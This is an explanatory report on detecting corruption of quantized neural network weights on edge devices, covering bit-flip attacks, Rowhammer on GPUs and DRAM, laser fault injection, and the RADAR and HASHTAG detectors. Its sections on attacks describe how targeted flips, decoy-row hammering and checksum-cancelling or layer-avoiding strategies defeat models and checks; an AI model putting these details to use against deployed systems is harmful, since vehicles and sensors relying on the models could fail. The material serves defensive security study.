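# Runtime Integrity Checking of Quantized Models on Edge Devices: Detection on the Device, Repair from the Cloud

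## What is a runtime integrity check, and why separate detection from repair?

A runtime integrity check is a test that a device repeats while it uses a neural network, to find out whether the network's parameters in memory are still the ones the developer approved. The devices here are edge devices, such as cameras, vehicles, sensors and phones, which run a network themselves instead of sending their data to a server. Running the network locally keeps personal data on the device, shortens response times and works without a connection, as Huang, Zheng and colleagues note in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones. It also puts the network outside the developer's control, where an attacker or a memory fault can alter it after delivery. Rakin, He and Fan pointed out in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) that small devices usually lack effective data integrity checks.

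In one design, the device runs a lightweight check and raises an alarm if the check fails. A cloud server, which has a clean copy of the network and far more computing power, then does the repair.

### From a trained weight to a stored byte

A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. Training changes the weights in very small steps, so developers normally store them as 32-bit floating-point numbers during training. Before deployment, they convert the weights to small integers, usually 8 bits long. This conversion, called quantization, cuts storage to about a quarter and lets the device use integer arithmetic. Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, stores all network weights as 8-bit integers, according to *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

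Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the rule that connects the stored integer with the number it stands for:

real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

The scale is a positive real number that many weights share, often all the weights in a layer. The zero point is the integer that represents a real value of 0. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which defines a widely used format for phones and small devices, always sets the zero point of weights to 0 and limits their integers to between −127 and 127, so a weight's real value is the scale times its integer.

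Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27. Dividing by 127 gives a scale of 0.01. A trained weight of 0.0512 equals 5.12 steps of 0.01, which rounds to 5, so the device computes with 0.05. Such rounding errors usually do little harm. Rakin and colleagues converted four image classifiers to 8 bits, and each lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Small networks can lose more, so Jacob and colleagues simulate the rounding during training to help these networks adapt to it.

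The device stores the 5 as a byte in two's complement, the usual encoding for signed integers. The top bit represents −128 and the other seven represent 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the effect of a bit flip depends on which bit it changes.

| Stored byte | Integer | Real value at scale 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 00000101 (intact) | 5 | 0.05 |
| 00000100 (lowest bit flipped) | 4 | 0.04 |
| 10000101 (top bit flipped) | −123 | −1.23 |

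Flipping the top bit of a small weight reverses its sign and makes its magnitude almost as large as any in its layer. During inference (the use of the trained network on new data), the device multiplies each integer weight by an integer input and adds the products in a 32-bit sum. For an input of 100, the original weight of 5 would add 500 to that sum, but the altered weight of −123 subtracts 12,300, and the error carries into the later layers.

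A few parameters keep 16 or 32 bits. Jacob and colleagues store biases, the constants a layer adds to its sums, as 32-bit integers because each bias is added to many outputs, and a rounding error in it would shift them all in the same direction. These high-precision tensors (arrays of numbers) take up very little space, but *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that they are a weak point.

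The device stores the finished model as a file in flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. When the application starts, it copies the weights into working memory, normally DRAM, whose cells hold each bit as a small electric charge. The processor loads the weights into its cache when it needs them. The same 5 exists in the developer's archive, in flash, in DRAM and briefly in the cache, and a change to one copy does not change the others. A golden copy is a complete copy that is known to be correct and is kept where the attacker cannot change it. The developer's archive normally serves as one.

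### Checking at load time and at runtime

Software suppliers have long protected files with digital signatures. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short number that in practice changes whenever the file does, and signs it with a private key. Before loading the file, the device recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on hidden malicious behaviour in language models, includes a similar verifier that uses a signed list of hashes and rejects a model if any file is missing, extra or different. In a trial on a full-size model, it passed the untouched version and, after the attack, flagged exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed. According to the paper, the verifier cannot detect changes made at runtime, after verification.

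The signature check verifies the file in flash when the model loads, but the device computes with the copy in DRAM. If a bit flips in DRAM a minute later, it can change a working weight from 5 to −123. The file still holds 5, so it would pass the signature check again. A roadside camera may go months without a restart, and a load-time check runs only once in that time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists this gap between verification and execution as a threat to models.

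Encrypting the weights in memory does not prevent undetected corruption. *Tessera* (2026), a design that streams encrypted weights from DRAM to an edge device's accelerator chip, uses an encryption mode in which flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. Someone able to write to the DRAM could therefore corrupt the weights without being detected, which the paper describes as a security-critical gap.

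A runtime check reads the weights from the memory that the device computes with. Before deployment, the developer derives reference values from the golden copy. These are short checksums or hashes, one for the whole model or one for each layer or group of weights. In service, the device computes the same values from its working copy and compares them with the reference values. Storing a golden copy on the device for direct comparison would take as much space as the model itself. The 8-bit weights of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, fill 11.7 megabytes. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) derives 5.6 kilobytes of reference values for this model, which fit into protected memory on the processor chip.

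A mismatch shows that some weight has changed but not how much harm the change does, so the check reacts the same way to a harmless bit flip and a ruinous one. *TERMon* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that weight checks miss problems that leave the weights intact, such as a drifting sensor or an input designed to deceive the network. It proposes monitoring the network's behaviour instead.

### What can change a model in service

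Random memory faults are the mildest cause of corruption. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Quantization provides much of this protection because bit flips cannot push an 8-bit integer outside its narrow range, while they can make a floating-point number extremely large. In the unquantized version of the same network, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to make the network useless.

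An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs far fewer flips. Rakin and colleagues introduced a gradient-guided bit search, which assumes that the attacker knows every weight and has a small batch of sample inputs. The gradient measures how strongly the network's error responds to each bit. The search uses it to pick a candidate in every layer, tries the candidates in turn, keeps the flip that raises the error most, and repeats the process on the damaged network. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 13 flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing. The model has 93 million weight bits, so a detector has to find about one changed bit in seven million.

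Thirteen is the median of five trials, and the flips were simulated changes to the stored numbers, not faults in a physical memory chip. Other networks also failed after few flips. AlexNet, an older classifier, failed after 17, and ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18, failed after 11. Storing the weights in 6 or 4 bits instead of 8 gave no consistent protection in tests on smaller networks. Training the network to tolerate single flips did not help either, because some of its many bits always remained vulnerable. The attack that Abumandour and colleagues published in November 2026 does not require full knowledge of the weights, a requirement that once looked like a serious obstacle to such attacks.

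Replacing the model file is cruder and often easier, since anyone who installs an app also gets its model file. Huang and colleagues describe several such attacks on phone apps. One, DeepPayload, adds a branch to the network that reacts only to a chosen trigger in the input. Another, TYPHON, changes selected weights but keeps the results correct for ordinary inputs. A load-time signature does help against these attacks, provided the attacker has not also disabled the verifier.

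The cause of the corruption also determines which repair will work. Reloading the weights from flash fixes a bit flip in DRAM, but if an attacker has replaced the file in flash, reloading brings back the attacker's model. An attacker who flipped the bits in DRAM on purpose can flip them again after the reload.

### From alarm to restored service

Engineers who protect firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, faced the same problem earlier. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, organised the defence around protection, detection and recovery. NIST released the final version in May 2018. For a model on an edge device, five steps follow a successful attack or a fault.

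| Step | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The device recomputes checksums or hashes of its weights and compares them with the reference values | Simple arithmetic and a few kilobytes of protected memory |
| Contain | The device stops acting on the model's outputs or switches to a fallback | Little computation, but a rule, fixed in advance, for working without the model |
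| Report | The device sends the alarm and evidence of what it is running | A connection and a secret key |
| Repair | The device receives a clean model, or a patch for the altered parts, or a retrained model | A golden copy; for retraining, also training data and a powerful computer; permission to install |
| Verify | The device checks the new weights, and perhaps some test outputs, before it resumes service | Reference values that match the installed version |

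Repair takes far more resources than detection, and the amount depends on the type of repair. Reloading or patching requires a golden copy of the weights and a way to deliver it. Retraining requires much more, and *Enabling Deep Learning on Edge Devices* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which a remote server retrains the model and sends updates to the devices. A bit flip alone doesn't justify retraining, because the original weights are still good. Retraining makes sense when the developer wants a model that better resists the next attack.

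Repair may also need a person's decision. Regenscheid distinguishes an authentic update, which can be shown to come unaltered from the manufacturer, from an authorized one, which the owner has agreed to install. Some owners will want to approve each recovery so that they learn something went wrong and can save evidence before a clean copy overwrites it. Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits many devices at once. But Regenscheid warns that if it always restores the version the attacker has already defeated, devices may cycle between attack and recovery.

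*Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (Yoo, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a small version of this loop on a Jetson, a compact edge computer. The model estimated pressure and flow inside a heat exchanger. In each of twelve runs, the researchers either altered a weight or shut down the process running the model. The system then started a replacement and compared its outputs with archived ones before using it. All twelve replacements passed, after 3.78 to 4.63 seconds. The model used unquantized 32-bit floating-point weights. Recovery was local, so these times don't include waiting for a server.

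### Why the work divides between device and cloud

Detection has to run often and on the device that holds the weights. If a camera sent its copy of ResNet-18 to a server for comparison, every check would require uploading 11.7 megabytes, and checks would stop whenever the connection did. Repair is rare, and it requires things that a small device has little room for, or that its owner would rather not leave on a machine an attacker may control. Some repair can still happen on the device. Regenscheid considers local recovery the fastest option in most cases and the only one without a network, but many devices lack the storage for it. He recommends that devices support both local and network recovery where they can.

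The first detectors for quantized models already assumed some division between detection and repair. *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (Liu et al., 2020) treats fast and accurate detection as the problem to solve before "retraining or model reloading". Its detector also aims to distinguish deliberate attacks from random flips, so that the device can avoid a resource-intensive repair when accuracy has not suffered. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) computes reference hashes before deployment and checks the model against them during inference. If the hashes differ, the device alerts the user, who must then remove the model and reload the weights from the source.

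After an alarm, a system can halt and wait to download a clean copy of the model, or hand over to a secondary system, but Li and colleagues warn that either option may take considerable time. Their detector instead sets the suspect weights to zero immediately, which restores most of the lost accuracy without a download.

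## Has a running model been corrupted on real hardware?

Researchers have corrupted running neural networks on a workstation graphics card and on a server, using only a program with ordinary user privileges on the same machine. The evidence for phones and vehicle computers is indirect. Their type of memory is vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but the best-known attacks on it aimed to take over the device rather than damage a model. There seems to be no public record of anyone altering a model's weights in a product in use.

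### From a simulated flip to a physical one

The simulated attack on ResNet-18 assumed that the attacker could flip any chosen bit, which is not possible on a real memory chip. The usual physical method is Rowhammer, which targets DRAM. The cells of a DRAM chip are arranged in rows, and each time the chip opens a row, cells in the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip refreshes every row's charge many times a second, but a program that opens one row thousands of times between refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell enough to flip its bit, even without permission to write to that cell.

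Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and the victim's weights have to be stored in them. Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory in which one bit in 100 million could flip. At that rate, the memory holding all of ResNet-18 would contain about one weak cell. Three earlier attacks, all of which need to flip particular bits, never reduced any model to random guessing in this simulation.

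Since the DDR4 generation, DRAM chips have had a built-in defence that detects rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by opening many decoy rows as well. Some servers and workstations also use error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which typically repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two.

### Graphics cards and servers

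*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 (graphics DRAM). The attacker runs ordinary code on a card shared with the victim, with ECC switched off. Hammering four sections of the memory for 30 hours each flipped eight bits. The same campaign produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

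They then used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers, shifting the victim's data up to 50 times so that the weak cell held part of a different weight. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight and cut average accuracy from 71% to below 0.1%. The other two hit less important bits and never lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

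The flips that destroyed the floating-point classifiers would probably have had no noticeable effect in the weights of a quantized one, because an 8-bit integer has no exponent. Only one of the eight weak cells sat at the top bit of a byte. The others could change an 8-bit weight by at most 64 steps, and a few random flips in a quantized network's weights rarely harm it.

Later attacks produced far more flips. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards. They flipped bits on 16 of 17 A6000 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, but on none of eight cards from the newer Ada generation. The vulnerable cards had from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so an attacker cannot assume that two cards of the same model have the same weak spots. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that an attack called GeForge also caused 1,171 flips on a consumer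 card, the RTX 3060.

By September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had reported 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Ampere GPU models, compared with 550,000 for the best attacks on ordinary DDR4 memory. It too found no flips on the Ada cards tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2 memory. Those cards may resist Rowhammer, or flipping their bits may only require a different access pattern.

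NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main protection. With ECC enabled on an A6000, Lin and colleagues still caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it wrongly treated as corrected. A detected but uncorrected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The attack caused about one of these an hour, and with resets taking about 20 minutes, the researchers estimate 5.5 hours of downtime a day. Most of the errors that ECC cannot correct therefore cause downtime instead of silent corruption. Operators can also watch the card's count of corrected errors, where a sudden rise suggests hammering, but the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

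An attacker can corrupt a model by flipping a bit elsewhere in memory, even if there are no weak cells under the weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) targeted the page tables, the card's record of which memory each program may use. By corrupting an entry, an ordinary program on an A6000 without ECC gained read and write access to all of the card's memory. An attacker with that access could write any value to any weight. *GPUBreach* instead changed a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut model accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% without changing any weights. It also took full control of the host computer, where an attacker could switch off any checker that runs as ordinary software.

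Quantized models have also failed on real memory. DeepHammer, an attack from 2020, placed a victim's weights on weak cells in ordinary DRAM, but the attacker had to know the exact weights and flip exact bits. In November 2026, Abumandour and colleagues removed both requirements by targeting the high-precision tensors. Their attack ran as an unprivileged process on a server and reduced the median accuracy of ten models with 8-bit weights to within about two percentage points of random guessing.

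### Phones and embedded computers

The Drammer attack extended Rowhammer to mobile devices in 2016. Phones and many embedded computers use LPDDR, a low-power type of DRAM, and researchers have since attacked it from the graphics unit built into an ARM processor. Newer memory generally needs fewer row openings to flip a bit. Hu and colleagues cite minimums of about 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4.

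In 2022 researchers took over a fully updated Chromebook within 45 minutes, despite the built-in defences of its LPDDR4x memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues list LPDDR4 through LPDDR6 as vulnerable, based on earlier work. An attacker who controls the whole device can overwrite the model. Corrupting a quantized model from an app without taking over the phone is harder, and these results do not show whether it would work.

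Edge servers often use the same memory as desktop computers. *Phoenix*, an attack on the current DDR5 generation, flipped bits on all 15 devices it was tested on. Attacks succeed less often without expert tuning, and fully automated ones flip bits on about one computer in eight. Malicious hardware can also carry out the attack. *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) flipped bits in DDR4 memory from hardware connected to an expansion slot or a Thunderbolt port.

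### Laser faults on a microcontroller

Many small sensors have no DRAM, so Rowhammer can't corrupt their models. A microcontroller, a simple processor with its memory on the same chip, usually keeps the model in flash and reads the weights from there. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) reports a laser attack on that reading step on a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3 with 128 kilobytes of flash.

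They opened the chip from the back and aimed an infrared laser at the flash while the processor loaded a 32-bit word. By moving the laser, they could repeatably turn any chosen bit of the word from 0 to 1. With a second laser spot, they set two bits at once. They could not turn a 1 into a 0, but an attacker wouldn't need to, because setting the top bit makes a stored 5 load as −123. The flash keeps the correct value, so a later check of the stored weights would find nothing wrong.

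The experiment used a short test program rather than a neural network, and Dumont and colleagues left the attack on a network's weights to later publications. They also review an earlier experiment, DeepLaser, which used a laser to disrupt the code for activation functions, the simple operations a network applies to each layer's sums. Up to 40% of a layer's neurons had to be disturbed to make a small digit classifier wrong half the time.

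An attacker using a laser must physically possess the device, open the chip and have expensive equipment, and the attack affects one device at a time. Disturbing the power supply or clock signal costs much less but gives the attacker less control over which bit changes.

### Faults without an attacker

Radiation and electrical disturbances also flip bits, and the flips accumulate on a device that rarely restarts. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) measured how many flips a small quantized network can take before its answers change. They ran three networks that classified satellite images, with 840 to 3,744 weights each, on a Cortex-M3 board. A debugger flipped one random bit in a chosen layer, and the board then processed all the test images. If every answer still matched the original network's, the debugger flipped another bit. Once an answer changed, the researchers recorded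 the flips and reloaded clean weights. They repeated this until each layer had produced 100 wrong answers.

The test used a real board, but radiation did not cause the faults. The test is also strict because it counts a single changed answer as a failure, while most studies of bit flips measure accuracy over a whole dataset.

The layers nearest the input failed soonest, which suggests checking or reloading them more often. Most wrong answers came from flips in the low-order bits, while flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights mostly crashed the program. These two findings need more caution because they are hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, in which flipping the sign bit changes a weight the most. Guimarães and colleagues also do not explain how a changed weight would crash an integer calculation.

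They also report that packing two 4-bit weights into each byte makes a network much less reliable than giving each weight its own byte. But they count failures per bit flip. The unpacked version occupies twice as many bits, so random faults hit it twice as often, and much of its advantage would disappear if failures were counted per hour.

*SPINE* shows how many flips a network survives, but planning maintenance also requires knowing how often bits flip in a device's memory in service. That rate depends on the chip and its surroundings, and it will be higher in orbit than on the ground. ResNet-18 has about 3,100 times as many weight bits as the largest network on the board, so at the same rate per bit it would collect flips that much faster, although each flip would usually matter less. Guimarães and colleagues plan further tests under real radiation.

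### Incidents in products

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone altering a model's weights in a deployed product, either by flipping bits or by replacing the file. Researchers developed DeepPayload and TYPHON, the attacks on phone apps that Huang and colleagues describe. These attacks show that replacing a model in an app is practical, but they aren't evidence that criminals do it.

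The lack of reported cases may mean that such attacks are rare, since an attacker who can run code on a device often has more profitable things to do than spoil its image classifier. For bit flips, however, it is very weak evidence. A camera without a runtime check cannot distinguish a corrupted weight from a difficult image, and restarting it reloads the clean file and erases the evidence from DRAM. The lack of reports is somewhat stronger evidence for replaced files, if someone has been looking, because a replaced file stays in storage and can be found by comparing its hash with the developer's.

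### Which threat matters most on which device

There are no incidents to count, so the ranking below is a judgement based on who can reach a device and what researchers have achieved on similar hardware.

| Device | Most pressing | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed sensor with a microcontroller | Random faults that build up between restarts | A replaced model | Laser or other physical fault injection |
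| Shared edge server | Rowhammer from another user's program | A replaced model | Random faults |
| Vehicle computer | A replaced model | Random faults | Rowhammer |

A sealed sensor runs no third-party programs, which rules out the usual route for Rowhammer. Random faults are the main concern, especially at high altitude or in orbit, because the sensor may run unattended for months. An attacker could also replace the model through the update channel or a debugging port. The update channel is the more serious risk because it may reach every sensor of the same type. Laser attacks are the least concern unless a single sensor is valuable enough to justify using a laboratory.

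On a shared edge server, untrusted users routinely run code on the same machine as the model, and the attacks on graphics cards and server memory required no more access than that. Rowhammer is the main threat if the server has an Ampere card with GDDR6 or memory with known bit flips. On hardware where researchers have found no flips, the main threat is replacement of the model file, which an intruder with administrator rights can do without any special technique. ECC handles most random faults.

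Replacing the model ranks first among the threats to a vehicle because it is the most direct attack. Owners and workshops have the vehicle for years, some of them may want to change how it behaves, and it accepts software updates. Random faults rank second because a large fleet runs for so many hours that even rare errors will occur somewhere, and a wrong output can injure someone. Rowhammer ranks lower because the attacker first needs a foothold, such as a malicious app or a device plugged into a port with direct memory access. It would rank higher if the manufacturer let third-party apps share memory chips with the driving model.

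## How can a device check its weights during inference?

During inference, a detector can read each layer's weights after the processor loads them into its cache. This avoids fetching them from memory a second time, and the device checks the copy it is about to use.

The check must take little computation because it repeats with every image. Some detectors compute very little for each weight, others check only a few layers, and one plants decoy weights to attract the attacker. A device with fast enough hardware can instead hash every weight each time. ECC memory would correct many flips before they reached a detector, but some embedded computers don't have it, including NVIDIA's Nano and Jetson AGX Xavier (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Aegis*).

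### Two check bits for each group of weights

RADAR, the detector that Li and colleagues designed, exploits the gradient-guided bit search's tendency to flip the top bit of a weight. They ran the search 100 times on each of two 8-bit models, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, hit the top bit, as did 913 of the 1,000 on ResNet-18. Most of the targeted weights were also small, with integer values between −32 and 32. A detector that reliably detects top-bit flips will therefore detect most of the flips this attack makes.

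Before deployment, the developer divides each layer's weights into groups and adds up the weights in each group. Two bits derived from the sum, M, serve as the group's reference value:

S_A = floor(M / 256) mod 2

S_B = floor(M / 128) mod 2

Here "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. During inference, the device recomputes both bits and raises an alarm if either has changed.

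For example, if a group's four weights are 5, −3, 12 and 7, their sum is 21, so both check bits are 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of the first weight, 5 becomes −123 and the sum falls to −107. Dividing −107 by either 128 or 256 and rounding down gives −1, which is odd, so both check bits change to 1 and the device raises the alarm.

Any odd number of top-bit flips in one group changes S_B, because each flip moves the sum up or down by 128. Two flips either move the sum by 256, which changes S_A, or cancel out. Suppose the attacker also flips the top bit of the second weight, changing it from −3 to 125. The first weight has dropped by 128 and the second has risen by 128, so the sum is 21 again and the plain checksum does not detect the attack.

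RADAR's answer is a secret sign mask. A random 16-bit key, different for each layer, determines which weights the device negates before adding them up. If the key negates the second weight, the two flips no longer cancel:

| Weights in the group | Plain sum | S_A, S_B | Sum with second weight negated | S_A, S_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −3, 12, 7 (intact) | 21 | 0, 0 | 27 | 0, 0 |
| −123, −3, 12, 7 (one flip) | −107 | 1, 1 | −101 | 1, 1 |
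| −123, 125, 12, 7 (two opposite flips) | 21 | 0, 0 | −229 | 1, 0 |

Even with the mask, some pairs of bit flips go undetected. With a random key, any two top-bit flips in the same group cancel half the time, even if they go in the same direction, which the plain sum always catches. But an attacker without the key cannot tell which pairs will cancel, and the check detects any pair that doesn't.

Li and colleagues also interleave the weights, forming each group from weights that lie far apart in the layer. In a layer of 128 weights with eight groups, the first group contains weights 0, 8, 16, and so on up to 120. Several flips from one attack are then less likely to land in the same group. The device can keep the spacing secret so that the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group. RADAR found only about seven of ten flips on ResNet-20 with groups of 64 and no interleaving, and about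 9.6 of ten on ResNet-18 with interleaving.

They then tested an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the key or the spacing. This attacker adds ten more flips to cancel the effect of the original ten on the checksum. Detection on ResNet-20 dropped sharply without interleaving but stayed close to the level for the ordinary attack with it.

A single flagged group is enough to raise an alarm, so the check can miss some flips and still detect an attack. A separate simulation made ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights, with groups of 32. All ten went undetected in about one round in 100,000. A real layer has many more groups, so random flips would pair up and cancel even less often.

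RADAR is much worse at detecting flips in the lower bits. Flipping the second-highest bit of the first weight in the example turns 5 into 69 and raises the sum to 85, so both check bits stay at 0. Li and colleagues propose a third check bit, floor(M / 64) mod 2, which catches this flip but increases check-bit storage by half. They consider two bits enough in most cases because an attacker who avoids the top bits needs more flips, about 30 instead of ten on ResNet-20.

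### The price of small groups

For ResNet-18, Li and colleagues recommend groups of 512 weights. The model's 11.7 million weights then form about 22,850 groups, which take up about 5.6 KiB at two bits per group.

They compared this with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), the standard error check in networks and storage. A CRC treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number, subtracting without borrowing, and keeps the remainder. A 13-bit CRC catches every one-bit or two-bit error in a group of 512 weights. It needs 36.4 kilobytes of storage because it keeps 13 bits per group instead of two.

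CRC also took longer. ResNet-18 needed 3.268 seconds per image without any check. RADAR added 0.060 seconds, or 1.8%, and the 13-bit CRC added 0.317 seconds, or 9.7%. RADAR without interleaving added only 0.6%. The relative overhead is larger for small models, and RADAR with groups of eight added 5.3% to ResNet-20. All these times come from a simulation of eight Arm Cortex-M4F cores running at 1 GHz. Hardware support for CRC would reduce the difference between CRC and RADAR.

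The storage comparison also assumes that the device must identify which group has changed. If an alarm for the whole layer is enough, a 32-bit CRC for each of ResNet-18's 21 layers would take 84 bytes in total. RADAR uses small groups because it sets every weight in a failed group to zero.

This works because most weights are close to zero already. Replacing a 5 with 0 causes a much smaller error than replacing it with −123. Group size then determines how many good weights the device throws away along with each bad one. After ten flips, ResNet-18's accuracy had fallen from 69.8% to 0.18%, and zeroing the flagged groups restored most of it:

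| Weights per group | Reference values | Accuracy after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.3 KB | 66.3% |
| 256 | 11.2 KB | 65.0% |
| 512 | 5.6 KB | 60.7% |

The abstract of the paper gives a recovered accuracy above 69%, which is higher than any result in its own table.

With groups of 512, zeroing ten groups removes 5,120 weights, or 0.04% of the model, yet accuracy stays nine percentage points below normal. Part of that loss probably comes from flips that RADAR missed. Zeroing can keep a camera useful while it waits for a clean copy, but a nine-point loss may be too much for a vehicle. Li and colleagues also tested only attacks that chose flips for the harm they do directly, not attacks that choose them for the harm that zeroing does.

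Larger models need more protected memory. A language model with seven billion weights would need about 3.4 megabytes of reference values at RADAR's recommended group size for ResNet-18. One way to avoid storing these values is to put the check inside the weights. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) describes LIMA, which changes the lowest bits of the weights so that the lowest bit of a group's sum matches the top bit it protects. The device only has to add up the weights and check whether the two bits still match. *SILK* (2026) applies in-place checks to language models with low-bit weights and authenticates the weights as they stream in for inference.

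### Hashing only the vulnerable layers

HASHTAG, the detector by Javaheripi and Koushanfar, saves time by checking only the layers that an attacker is most likely to hit. It reduces all the weights in such a layer to a single byte with the Pearson hash, which needs one table lookup per weight. The table T contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from 0, the device updates a running hash h with each weight x in turn:

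new h = T[old h XOR x]

XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. After the last weight, h is the layer's hash.

For example, with two-bit weights, let T map 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 0, 3 and 1. For the weights 1, 3 and 2, the running hash is 0, then 1, then 1. If the first weight changes from 1 to 3, the running hash becomes 1, then 3, then 0. The final hash is now 0 instead of 1, so the device detects the change.

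Changing a single weight always changes the final hash. T gives a different output for every input, so once the running hash is wrong, it stays wrong as long as the remaining weights are unchanged. A second changed weight can restore the correct hash, but only if it takes one particular value. In the miniature version, the third weight would have to change from 2 to 0.

If two or more 8-bit weights change, the chance that the hash still comes out right is about one in 256, or 0.4%, no matter how many change. Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed this by changing between two and 16 elements in streams of 1,000. If an attacker alters several weights in each of two checked layers, the chance that both hashes come out right is one in 65,536. Javaheripi and Koushanfar call this figure a lower bound on detection, but it is the chance that the check misses the attack.

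The order in which the device feeds weights into the hash is secret. Without it, an attacker who knows the hash function and even the table cannot work out which second flip would restore the hash. If one check misses a change, later checks will miss it too, because the same altered weights give the same hash. Changing the order would give the device a new chance to find the change, but the developer would then have to compute new reference values from the golden copy.

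To choose the layers, Javaheripi and Koushanfar estimate how much the network's error would grow if a weight changed sign. Changing the sign of a weight p shifts it by 2p, so the change in error is roughly 2p times the gradient for that weight. This gives the score

sensitivity of p ∝ (p × gradient)²

A single backward pass through the network, normally used in training, provides all the gradients. A layer's score is the average sensitivity of its five most sensitive weights, because the attack rarely hit any layer more than about five times.

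The estimate is rough because flipping the top bit does more than change the sign, turning 5 into −123 rather than −5. The score therefore favours large weights, although Li and colleagues found that the attack tends to target small ones. The ranking still worked on ResNet-20, where the two highest-scoring layers were also the ones the attack hit most.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the gradient-guided attack 50 times on each of six models and increased the number of checked layers until HASHTAG detected every attack. They measured the hashing time on a Jetson TX2, an embedded board with an Arm processor and a graphics unit:

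| Model | Layers checked | Hashing time | Inference on graphics unit | Hashing as share of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 1 of 11 | 0.1 ms | 110.7 ms | 0.09% |
| ResNet-20 | 2 of 20 | 0.1 ms | 59.4 ms | 0.17% |
| AlexNet | 1 of 8 | 1.3 ms | 240.7 ms | 0.54% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 of 21 | 0.7 ms | 198.5 ms | 0.35% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 of 37 | 1.8 ms | 229.7 ms | 0.78% |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 of 53 | 0.1 ms | 182.2 ms | 0.05% |

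Each layer needs 257 bytes of protected storage, 256 for its table and one for its hash. That is about half a kilobyte for ResNet-18.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG has an overhead of 0.03% or less and is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR. To get these figures, they divide the hashing time by the inference time on the board's main processor, which took 20.9 seconds to run ResNet-18. Few products would run a network that slowly when a graphics unit on the same board is about 100 times faster. The RADAR figures also come from a different, simulated processor. The shares in the table above are more realistic, although software optimized for the board would shorten inference and raise them. If ResNet-18 took 20 milliseconds, the same 0.7 milliseconds of hashing would add 3.5%.

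### What happens when the attacker avoids the checked layers

Detecting all 50 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The choice of attack matters more than this uncertainty. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers HASHTAG checks, but the attack they ran searches the whole network, as it would on an unprotected model. An attacker with this knowledge could search only the unchecked layers. The tests don't show how many more bit flips that attack would need, or whether it would work at all.

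In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-20 three times, using different sample inputs and 20 bit flips each time. Each attack concentrated on a few layers, but no layer received a flip in all three. This is some evidence that attacks can go through different layers, which argues against relying on one fixed layer for checking. It is also consistent with HASHTAG, which needed two layers for the same model. The result does not rule out that some small set of layers would be enough.

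HASHTAG's tests also covered only attacks that ruin overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe stealthier attacks that make the network misclassify one chosen input, or any input with a certain trigger, while other results stay correct. One of these flips bits only in the final layer. A hash detects any single changed weight in a layer it covers, whatever the attacker's aim, but HASHTAG ranks layers by overall error, so it may not select the final layer.

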